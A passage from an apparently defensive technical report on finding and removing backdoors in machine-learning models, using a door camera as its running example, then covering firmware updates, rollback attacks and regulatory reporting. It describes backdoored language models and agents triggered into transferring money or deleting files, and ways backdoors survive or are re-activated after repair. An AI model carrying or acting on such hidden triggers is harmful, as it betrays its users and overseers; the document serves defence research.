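If tests can miss a backdoor, a maker may prefer a defence that works whether or not a backdoor is present. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several such defences. In one, the contractor proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the maker could supply. Such a proof doesn't help when the maker is paying for the contractor's expertise and has no agreed program to check.

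Another option is to average the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input. Inputs that are close together then get similar answers, so a trigger that makes only a small change stops working. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how the attacker built the model. The maker must choose in advance how large a change to protect against, and an attacker who knows that limit can use a larger change. More noise raises the limit but lowers accuracy. This method seems poorly suited to the door camera, because noise strong enough to hide a printed patch would probably hide faces as well.

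Kaneko reports that Goldwasser and other colleagues published a method in 2025 that removes backdoors without detecting them. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues studied whether a defender can recognise triggered inputs as they arrive. They showed that this is feasible whenever the attacker chooses the backdoored function from a class that can be learned efficiently. For broader classes, it can be infeasible under a strong cryptographic assumption.

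### The record of real cases

The backdoors researchers have documented in shipped firmware, such as the 3S Vision password and the hidden programs in Zbtlink's routers, were written as code. Gu, Souly, Yang and their colleagues planted the learned backdoors in their experiments themselves. None of this work describes a confirmed case in which poisoned training data put a backdoor into a product's firmware.

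Finding no backdoored models in shipped devices is weak evidence that none exist if investigators have tested only a few models. Suppose makers have shipped 10,000 different models and ten of them are backdoored. If investigators test 1% of the models, chosen at random, and recognise half of the backdoors they test, the chance that they find none is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. If no model were backdoored, the chance would be 100%, so finding none barely helps to distinguish the two cases. If investigators tested half of the models instead, they would find none of the ten only about 6% of the time, and finding none would be much stronger evidence.

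Recognising half may also be optimistic. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for language models, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. *ToxScreen* (2026), another benchmark, criticises earlier work for assuming that the defender already knows something about the trigger. A maker could reasonably dismiss a flag as a false alarm if nobody had a working trigger. Even with one, the maker could call the problem an ordinary model error unless someone had the training records. Baines faced neither obstacle with the Zbtlink router, because anyone could examine the program he had found.

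## Removing a backdoor from a model

Once the door camera's maker has found a working trigger, or has enough evidence to distrust the model without one, it must replace or repair the model's weights. If it kept the training data, it can delete the poisoned photographs and train again. If it knows only the trigger, it can train the model to ignore the trigger. If it has neither, it must make general changes to the weights and hope they remove the backdoor.

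### With the training data

Retraining is the most dependable repair because the new weights are never trained on poisoned data. It can start from random weights or from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training. The checkpoint must have been saved before training reached the first poisoned photograph, because a later one may already contain part of the backdoor.

If the maker recorded which photographs the dishonest supplier provided, it can delete all of them, including the clean ones. Otherwise it has to find the poisoned ones, and finding most of them may not be enough. In the toy calculation, 1,560 poisoned photographs raised the score of a stranger with the patch to +5. A filter that catches 90% of them leaves 156, which still bring the probability of "resident" to about 91%. Replacing the deleted photographs with clean ones could strengthen what remains of the backdoor,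 as Clarke and colleagues' experiments showed.

Activation clustering, a method from 2018, looks for poison by examining how the backdoored model processes its own training data. On the door camera it would work like this:

1. Run every training photograph labelled "resident" through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Pick two starting points among these activations and assign each photograph to the nearer one.
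3. Move each point to the average of its group, reassign the photographs, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. Delete the smaller group and retrain.

The model labels real residents by their faces and the mislabelled strangers by the patch, so the two sets should produce different activations. But the method always finds two groups, even in clean data. If the smaller group turned out to be night-time photographs, deleting it would leave a camera that works badly in the dark. Somebody should check the photographs before deleting any, which is easy when the suspicious ones all show the same patch.

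The method also needs a neural network's hidden layers, and many security products use decision trees, which have none. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works with either type of model. It first keeps only the features that matter most to the classification, four for network traffic and 16 for Windows programs. It then groups the examples labelled benign by similarity in those features. The largest group is presumably clean, so the defence trains a first classifier on that group and all the malicious examples.

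They then measure this classifier's loss on each remaining group. A group carrying the trigger should have a high loss, because the classifier has never learned to treat the trigger as benign. They add the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the training data, retrain, and repeat until they have accepted 80% of the groups. They either delete the examples in the other groups or overwrite those examples' most important features with values from accepted ones.

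| Data and share poisoned | Attack success, no defence | After deletion | After overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic, 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Network traffic, 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% |
| Network traffic, 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% |
| Windows programs, 1% | 34.27% | 7.04% | 25.13% |
| Windows programs, 2% | 59.42% | 20.98% | 68.18% |

Deletion worked much better than overwriting, though it threw away unusual but harmless examples. On Windows programs, the classifier flagged about 2.1% of harmless files after deletion, compared with about 1.6% after overwriting. That difference matters to an antivirus vendor, but overwriting did little to stop the attack on these programs and in one case left it more successful than before. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned examples no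 longer group together. Such a trigger would probably work less often.

A maker that retrains regularly also needs to check its new data, which may contain poison along with legitimate changes, such as a new style of hat. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, a 2024 paper by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues on intrusion and malware detectors, proposes separating the two by adding noise. The test gives an already poisoned model many noisy copies of an input and measures how far the average score moves, as a percentage of the original score. The score should change sharply if the noise damages a trigger, and less if the input is unfamiliar but legitimate. Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary. If the test holds up, a maker would have a reason to keep its backdoored model, safely isolated, for screening new data.

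### With only the trigger

A maker that knows which patch triggers the backdoor can photograph strangers holding it, label them correctly and continue training. In the toy model, each photograph lowers the weight v by 0.1 × p, where p is the current probability of "resident". The first steps are large because the model starts out confident in the wrong answer, so p is close to 1. Bringing the triggered score down from +5 to 0 takes about 60 photographs, and returning it to −3 takes about 280 in total, compared with the 1,560 needed to plant the backdoor.

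The approach works well on real image classifiers. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested it against four attacks on a ten-class task. The average attack success rate fell from 99.09% to 1.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 93.52%. However, the researchers had the exact trigger for this repair. A patch from trigger inversion may reproduce only part of what the model learned, and a repair that used such patches was less durable in their tests, so an investigator who can get the real patch should use it.

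It is also possible to edit the weights without training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, do this for language models. They average the activations at each layer with and without the trigger, and use the difference to define a "backdoor direction", b. If the layers can no longer write anything along b, the trigger should stop working. But b overlapped with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests, so removing b alone also weakened refusals. Their edit to a layer's output weights W therefore leaves the refusal directions R alone:

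W′ = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

Here u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. For example, suppose a layer's output is two numbers, (2, 1), the second of which controls refusal, and b is (0.8, 0.6). The output's strength along b is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The simplest way to remove b is to subtract 2.2b, which gives (0.24, −0.32). This has no strength along b, but the refusal signal is reversed. The edit above gives (−0.75, 1), which also has no strength along b and keeps the refusal signal at 1.

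Kim and colleagues report that their defence had the lowest average attack success rate of those they compared, including 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. They did not test whether the backdoor returns after further training. An image classifier has no refusals to protect, but in a door camera the direction for the patch might overlap with the directions for faces, so a careless edit could damage face recognition in the same way.

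An edit also has to reach the right part of the network, since a feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues studied language-switching models and found that features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave much more control than those in the attention and feed-forward parts. After they trained their analysis tool on extra triggered text, turning off selected residual-stream features reduced switching to French by up to 79 percentage points.

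### With neither

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest general repair to try. It relies on the model forgetting the backdoor, and experiments by Souly and colleagues have shown that this forgetting is unpredictable.

Pruning is meant to be more selective. A poisoned network may contain neurons that respond to the patch and little else. The maker runs clean photographs through the model, ranks the neurons by average activity, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to drop. Fine-pruning, a version from 2018, adds fine-tuning on clean data to restore any lost accuracy. The approach fails when the patch and ordinary faces activate the same neurons.

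Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In backdoor repair, the suspect network is the student, and the teacher guides its fine-tuning on clean inputs. Reese and colleagues cite a version that needed only 5% of the clean training data.

Selective amnesia is a more drastic method. The maker first trains the model on clean photographs with random labels until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor no longer works. The maker then retrains it with correct labels. Because the new data contains no trigger, the backdoor should not return. When Severi and colleagues tried this on a network-traffic classifier, the result depended heavily on how much clean data they had. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely.

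The TrojAI programme compared such repairs with a score called fidelity, which rewards a method for stopping the attack and penalises it for losing accuracy:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy counts. The results below are for street-sign classifiers.

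| Method | Attack success left | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for the last method. The lower figure is probably right, because averaging the formula over backdoored and clean models gives 0.94, assuming the originals scored close to 100%.

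The two better methods leave the model's weights unchanged, backdoor included, and add a second network that compares the activations for each new input with those for 300 reference images. That network was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored. A camera maker is unlikely to have such a collection, and a cheap camera may not have room for a second network. Pruning produces a repaired model, but it left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. Many of the models that a scanner flags may be clean, so pruning all of them could do more harm than the backdoors.

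Other TrojAI teams had more success with changes to the model itself. One method, MergeGuard, merges neighbouring layers and can make some networks up to 15% smaller without losing accuracy, which would suit a device with little memory. But Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that the backdoor is completely gone.

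### Unlearning a substitute trigger

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes the model will also stop responding to the unknown one.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning spreads in this way. They used eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed its capitalisation, and two produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers planted all eight in most of the models. The two Gaperon models already had the language backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

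They then removed one backdoor at a time, using 20 training steps for each. In 1% of the training texts, about 200 per removal, they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the normal continuation. A control model received the same amount of training without any triggers. Finally, they tested every trigger on 1,000 new texts.

In the larger Llama model, the control training had no effect on the backdoors, so forgetting does not explain the results. Removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing "BOB" left it almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent, with success rates that stayed near 100% on average when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. An attacker who wants one particular response, such as a fixed command, might therefore be the hardest to defend against this way.

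Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning spread between backdoors when removing each one changed the model's activations by similar amounts in the same places. In the Llama and Qwen models, their measure of the difference had an average rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with the remaining success rate. The measure helps explain the spread, but a defender can't use it as a guide because computing it for a backdoor requires the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor.

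The similar triggers are a bigger problem. The models may have learned to ignore any group of three strange words, which would not help against a different kind of trigger. The Gaperon results are still encouraging, because removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added themselves, also weakened the two language backdoors from pretraining. A defender facing an older, unknown backdoor would be in much the same position.

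*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested the full procedure with a wider range of triggers, including place names, network addresses, languages and a formal style. The model had 8 billion parameters and could use tools, and its backdoors made it take actions such as transferring money or deleting files. In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. The first survived intact in 15 cases and partly in 10, and in 19 its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. These counts leave 71 experiments, or about 62%, so they don't quite agree with the 56% figure.

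Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of what remained of the original one. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to say that it had noticed the trigger and then decline, the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The second method stopped the harmful action but deliberately kept the model's ability to recognise the trigger. Even after the first method, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired model.

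The procedure failed on another kind of model, the backdoored retriever described in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026). A retriever chooses which documents a language model reads before it answers. The substitute backdoor disappeared, but the original stayed. Clean fine-tuning, with or without first removing the smallest 30% of the weights, did no better. On one set of questions, the trigger lowered the answers' F1 score by 28 points before these repairs and by 29 to 30 points afterwards.

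Given these experiments, substitute unlearning is worth trying on a language model that nobody can retrain from clean data, but removing the substitute backdoor doesn't prove that the original is gone. None of these studies tested the method on a small image classifier like the door camera's.

### Backdoors that come back

A repair that lowers the attack success rate may only make the backdoor dormant. Min and colleagues checked for this by retraining repaired image classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean classifier learned almost nothing of the backdoor from so few poisoned images. But the attack success rate rose again to an average of about 82% in classifiers repaired by a leading pruning method and about 85% in those repaired by a leading fine-tuning method. The repairs had evidently left something in the weights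 that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

Classifiers repaired with the real trigger and correct labels held up. On the ten-class task, their average attack success rate rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. To find out why, the researchers mixed the backdoored weights W₀ with the repaired weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the ordinary repairs, more than 20% of the attack's success had returned by about the halfway point. For the repair that used the real trigger, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 2% until the mixture was more than 80% backdoored. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the attack failed, so they left the model close to the backdoored version.

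The researchers propose Path-Aware Minimization, which moves the model further from its backdoored weights. Each training step computes the gradient at a point a short distance back towards those weights, then applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the correction is larger. The method uses triggers reconstructed by inversion, so the defender doesn't need the real one.

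| Task and repair | Attack success after repair | After retraining with a little poison | Clean accuracy lost in repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, real trigger | 1.34% | 2.22% | 1.1 points |
| 10 classes, Path-Aware Minimization | 2.24% | 4.55% | 1.9 points |
| 200 classes, real trigger | 0.13% | 0.88% | 2.4 points |
| 200 classes, Path-Aware Minimization | 1.56% | 7.48% | 4.9 points |

That is a large improvement on the earlier methods, but it reduces accuracy more on the harder task, and some individual results are weaker than the averages. One of the three attacks on the 200-class task recovered to 14.26%.

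These tests always included some poisoned data in the retraining, so they don't show that a repaired backdoor returns after training on clean data. The camera maker risks bringing the backdoor back if it repairs the model but keeps buying training photographs from the same supplier.

An attacker may be able to revive a backdoor without retraining the model. Min and colleagues also calculated small changes to triggered images that raised the attack success rate in repaired models by an average of 66 percentage points. These changes are different for every image, so someone standing on a porch could hardly apply them. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) describes a slight change to the trigger that works across many images, which is closer to something a person could print. A repair that stops the original patch from working may therefore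 fail against a slightly altered one.

### An acceptance test

Before shipping a repaired model, the maker should measure its accuracy on clean inputs, test it with the known trigger and variants of it, and search again for other triggers. The maker has to do all of this on both the quantized model and the reference model. The test photographs must not include any used for the repair, and the maker should set the pass limits beforehand so that nobody is tempted to adjust them to the results.

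All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Before repair | Repaired reference model | Repaired 8-bit model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy on 10,000 photographs | 97.0% | 96.5% | 96.3% | At least 96.0% |
| Strangers labelled "resident", exact patch | 380 of 400 | 3 of 400 | 5 of 400 | At most 6 |
| The same, patch tilted | 352 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 46 of 400 | At most 6 |
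| The same, patch half covered | 240 of 400 | 2 of 400 | 4 of 400 | At most 6 |
| Smallest patch found by a fresh search | 60 pixels | 410 pixels | 395 pixels | At least 380 pixels |

The limit is six because, if six of 400 strangers get through, the maker can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. The limit for the fresh search comes from clean models of the same design, on which no patch smaller than 380 pixels worked. Comparing the camera's two classes would not work, for the reason given in the discussion of Neural Cleanse.

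The reference model passes every check, but the 8-bit model fails on the tilted patch. The repair may have left the scores for tilted patches barely on the "stranger" side of the threshold, so that rounding the weights moved some of them back across it. The maker could add tilted patches to the repair data, train further and convert the model again. It would then have to repeat every check, because the extra training could have lowered the accuracy or introduced a different weakness.

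A maker that never found the trigger can run only the first and last checks. Those are much weaker evidence, especially if the earlier search also failed to find the backdoor.

If the maker expects to keep training the model on new photographs, it can use one more test from Min and colleagues. It briefly trains both a copy of the repaired model and a clean model of the same design on data that includes a few photographs of strangers with the patch, labelled "resident". If the repaired copy learns to label strangers with the patch as residents much faster than the clean model does, traces of the backdoor remain, and the maker would do better to retrain from clean data.

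## Repairing devices already in use

After a repaired model passes its acceptance test, the maker still has to get it onto the cameras on people's doors. Retraining and testing may take weeks, and people will keep using those cameras in the meantime. The maker also shouldn't release an update as soon as it has one, because installing it usually erases the version investigators need to study.

### Preserving the evidence

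The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* warns that recovery schemes that overwrite firmware can destroy evidence of an attack, and asks designers to keep a copy of the attacked image where practical. The guidelines, which NIST finalised in 2018, are for PCs and servers, but most of the advice also applies to cameras.

The maker should copy the permanent memory of several affected cameras as well as saving the image on its own server, since someone may have altered a camera after it left the factory. Recording a hash of each copy lets the maker show later that it is unchanged. If investigators suspect that someone tampered with the weights in working memory, they need to copy that memory before anyone restarts the camera. The maker should also save the reference model, the conversion tool, the training photographs and the records of who supplied them.

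Some cameras save a picture each time they unlock the door, and the maker can ask owners for permission to search these pictures for the patch that triggers the backdoor. A picture of a stranger using the patch would show that the backdoor has been used outside the laboratory. In the EU, finding such a picture could also start a 24-hour deadline for reporting.

### Finding every affected product

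Suppose the maker sells four products that recognise faces:

| Product | Where its model came from |
|---|---|
| Door camera | The poisoned reference model, converted to 8 bits |
| Budget door camera | The same reference model, converted to 4 bits |
| Shared-house camera | A fine-tuned copy of the reference model |
| Garage camera | A different network, trained from scratch on the same supplier's photographs |

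The maker would find only the door camera if it searched firmware images for a hash of that camera's model file. It would also find the budget and shared-house cameras if it traced everything derived from the reference model. The garage camera shares no weights with the others but may have learned the same trigger, and the maker would find it only by tracing which models were trained on the photographs.

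A machine-learning bill of materials is an inventory that makes this kind of search possible. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, to include models and data sets. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for them in 2023 and 2024. An entry can give a model's version, hash and training data sets, and the model it was derived from. If the maker has such an inventory for every release, it can find the four products with a database query. Otherwise, staff have to unpack old images and ask colleagues what they remember.

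The inventory contains only what someone entered. An entry may list a data set but not the suppliers of its photographs, or give the hash of the reference model, which matches no file in any camera. It may omit the fact that staff used the poisoned model to label photographs for a newer one. If another company bought the model and adapted it, the resulting products will appear only in that company's records. An inventory also doesn't reveal backdoors, so it helps only after someone has found one.

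### Limiting harm before the repair is ready

*Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (Sasaki and Shimada, 2020) suggests that if a device may have a backdoor, a company could monitor it more strictly, give its software minimal permissions, and separate it from the rest of the network. These are sensible precautions against a code backdoor that takes commands over the network. They don't help much with the door camera, because the patch reaches the model through the lens. A camera on an isolated network will still unlock the door if it controls the lock directly.

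The maker therefore needs to stop the lock from opening when the model labels a face "resident". If the firmware has a setting for face unlocking, the maker may be able to switch it off remotely the same day, and residents can use their keys instead.

Switching off a feature can also be dangerous. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* (2022), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, discusses this risk. An owner may be using the feature in a safety-critical system, whether or not the manufacturer intended that, and an update that removes it could make the system unsafe. For example, a resident who can't use a key might be locked out. The maker should warn owners before it changes anything, and it can do so without publishing a picture of the patch.

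Requiring a second check keeps the feature available. Suppose the patch works 95% of the time and the camera also requires a random four-digit code, allowing three attempts. A stranger has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code, so the chance of passing both checks is 0.95 × 0.0003, or about one in 3,500. This assumes the two checks fail independently. A second camera would add much less protection if its model was trained on the same photographs.

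### How a signed update works

The IETF's working group on Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) is developing a standard format for such updates. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, set out the June 2026 draft. Each update has a manifest, a small signed file that describes the new image and how to install it. The device processes an update in five steps:

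1. It checks the signature on the manifest.
2. It checks that the update is for this type of device.
3. It downloads the image.
4. It installs the image.
5. It calculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

Many devices have two storage slots for firmware, so the running version can write the new one into the spare slot. If the power fails during the write, the old version is still intact.

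Because the update is signed, an intruder on the download server could block it but couldn't replace it. This is useful for very small devices. Microcontrollers running machine learning generally can't handle TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, but can manage secure boot, according to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues.

### Why devices must refuse old versions

The backdoored firmware has a valid signature too, and that signature remains valid after the maker releases a repair. In a rollback attack, an attacker who can send updates to a camera could send it the old version, then trigger the backdoor with the patch as before. MITRE's *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites real downgrade attacks by the hacking group BlackTech.

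To prevent this, every SUIT manifest has a sequence number that rises with each release, and the device must reject any manifest with a lower number than its current one. Suppose version 3 of the camera's firmware is clean, version 5 has the backdoor, and version 6 repairs it.

| Version on the camera | What happens if an attacker sends version 5 |
|---|---|
| 6, with a working check | The camera rejects it |
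| 6, with a faulty check | The camera may install it |
| 3, after a long time offline | The camera installs it, because 5 is higher than 3 |

AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a faulty check in go-tuf, a software library for fetching signed updates. For some files that describe an update, the library compared the new version number with zero instead of the last trusted number, so the check always passed.

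A correct check still doesn't protect the camera that has been offline, because it has no record of version 6. The IETF suggests giving manifests an expiry date, which works only if the device has a reliable clock. It also says that a maker's last firmware release should have no expiry date. Otherwise, a camera left unused for years might reject the repair.

The device may also restore the old version by itself. Moran and colleagues allow a device to fall back on an earlier valid version if the newest one fails, for example by crashing. Some devices keep a backup image in a hidden part of their memory and restore it when they detect damage. NIST warns that restoring a vulnerable version can lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. The maker therefore has to replace the backdoored model in the running version, the spare slot and the backup image.

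If a device blocks the old version, the owner can't go back to it if the new one has a fault. MITRE compares two policies. A device can refuse older versions as soon as it has installed the new one, or it can wait until the maker confirms that the new version works. Waiting gives the attacker more time to send the old version.

For a backdoor that can unlock doors, it seems better to run a short trial and then immediately block the old version. If the new firmware fails on 1% of cameras, a trial on 200 cameras has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of producing at least one failure, and a trial on 500 has a chance of over 99%. The maker should run the trial on cameras where it has already switched off face unlocking.

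MITRE points out that if a fault appears later, the maker can still return to an earlier version by giving it a new number and signing it again. But someone in a hurry might repackage version 5, which contains the backdoored model, as version 7, and every camera would accept it. The release system should therefore reject any model whose hash is on a list of withdrawn models.

NIST also discusses letting someone with physical access to a device install an older version, but cautions that this may be unsuitable where physical security is weak. A door camera is one example, since a burglar could use its buttons to install the older version.

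### Updating the model or the whole image

The same update system can deliver a complete image or just a new model. The IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2021) says that such a system can carry arbitrary data, such as settings and keys. The maker could replace only the model file on the door camera, but would probably have to replace the whole binary on a microcontroller that has just one.

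| | Model file only | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Small | Larger |
| Versions to test | The new model with every application version still in use | One fixed combination |
| Other changes | None | Can also change the application or runtime |
| Main risk | An old application may not suit the new model | A fault can stop the whole device from working |

If customers are still using four versions of the application, anyone who updates the model separately has to test the new model with all four, because the application may, for instance, apply a score threshold tuned to the old model. SUIT addresses this with the "component set", Moran and colleagues' term for parts that have to change together. They say that a device should check that a single update specifies all of them.

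Sending only the model file may also reduce the download very little, because some systems update the whole image by sending only the differences between the old and new versions. If only the model has changed, that update may be little larger than the model file. However, it works only if the camera already has the exact version that the differences were calculated from.

A separate model file can also receive weaker protection. NIST treats data hard-coded in a program as part of the code, so a model compiled into a single binary gets the same protection as the program. For separately stored data that matters to security, the device must check that a change is well-formed, for example that its values are in range, but authenticating the data is optional. A backdoored model is well-formed and would pass this check, so the maker should sign the model file and protect it against rollback, as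 it does the code.

### Confirming that the repair arrived

A SUIT device can produce a report listing the result of each update step. Suppose a maker has sold 20,000 cameras. After a month, 17,400 have reported success, 600 have reported a failure and 2,000 haven't reported. The maker can show that it has repaired 87% of the cameras. Counting only those that reported would give 97%, which is misleading because an unrepaired camera can still unlock a door without an internet connection.

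The report should include a hash of the model as well as the firmware's version number. Some devices can provide stronger evidence through remote attestation, in which trusted hardware measures the software and signs the result. Attestation can show which cameras are running the repaired firmware, but, like a valid signature, it can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. Sasaki and Shimada point out this limit and recommend inspecting software for backdoors again after each update.

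The 600 failures need investigating too. NIST has added a control to its main security catalogue that calls for a review of why a software update failed and a plan to fix the cause.

### Factory resets and password changes

Changing the password or resetting the device, as owners often do after a security warning, doesn't remove a learned backdoor. A password controls who can log in, but a stranger holding the trigger patch can use the backdoor without logging in.

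A factory reset normally restores the default settings but leaves the firmware, including the model, unchanged. On some devices it also reinstalls the original firmware from a backup copy. If the maker hasn't updated that copy, resetting a repaired camera could bring the backdoor back.

### Devices that can't be updated

Huckelberry and colleagues note that firmware updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems. The code or model may be in read-only memory, which protects it well against attackers but also prevents repairs. In other cases, the device has no way to receive an update, or the company that held the signing key has closed.

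Withdrawing the function is the fastest option if it can be disabled from outside the device. For example, if the lock has its own controller, the owner can set it to ignore the camera. The camera can still record visitors, but the label "resident" no longer gives anyone access. The camera might become dangerous again if the owner sold it to someone who didn't know about the problem.

Replacement makes more sense when the device has no other use. The maker must check that the new device's model wasn't trained on the same poisoned data, and it should collect or disable the old devices so that they aren't resold. A recall is a formal request from the maker or a regulator to return or correct every affected unit. It is expensive, but may be the only responsible choice for a car or medical device whose faulty model could injure someone. Removing a download from a website, as Zbtlink did with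 its router firmware, protects only people who haven't installed it yet.

An implanted medical device or a sensor inside a machine may be too risky or costly to remove quickly. The people responsible for it then have to weigh the danger of the backdoor against the danger of going without the device. A hospital might keep using a monitor whose backdoor is hard to trigger by accident, as long as staff check its readings another way.

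### Who has to be told

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. The reporting rules also cover products that makers sold before these dates. Cars and medical devices that are subject to certain other EU laws are exempt.

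Manufacturers must report two kinds of event to the responsible national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

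The 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

The Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so finding a working trigger in a laboratory isn't enough by itself. A picture of a burglar holding the trigger patch would probably qualify.

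The poisoning might still count as a severe incident even if nobody has used the trigger. Severe incidents include those capable of harming a product's ability to protect important functions, and unlocking a front door is surely an important function. It is less clear whether tampering with a supplier's photographs qualifies, so the maker should get legal advice immediately rather than wait for the investigation to finish. The Act also allows voluntary reports.

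From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a software bill of materials that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies. The Act defines this as a record of the components included in the product's software. A model would plausibly count as a component, but the photographs it was trained on aren't included in the camera. A company could therefore comply without keeping the records that would lead it to the garage camera.

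In the United States, a carmaker must notify the road-safety regulator within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. A medical device maker that begins a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health generally has ten working days to report it.

### Whether vulnerability catalogues fit

Much of a normal entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, would work for the door camera. It could identify the product, list version 5 as affected and version 6 as repaired, and describe the risk that a stranger can unlock the door.

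The cause is harder to classify. CVE entries usually refer to CWE, a companion list of weakness types. One category is embedded malicious code, but the camera's code is clean. Another covers recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly, which describes the backdoor's effect but not the fact that someone planted it. Cataloguers could use either, or add a new category for behaviour learned from poisoned data.

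A backdoored model is a bigger problem when several companies use it. Security teams typically search vulnerability catalogues by software name and version. A model inside a firmware image may have neither, and its hashes won't match across companies if each converted it differently. Those companies would find an entry for the reference model only if they had recorded where their models came from.

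Specialised catalogues don't automatically solve this. AVID is devoted to AI, yet its go-tuf entry concerns an ordinary programming error that already had a CVE number. For a learned backdoor, a useful entry would identify the reference model and its known derivatives, describe the type of trigger, and give the attack success rate and test conditions. It could omit a printable copy of the trigger patch, because owners can install the repair without one. The maker could share the copy privately with companies that have to test their own products.
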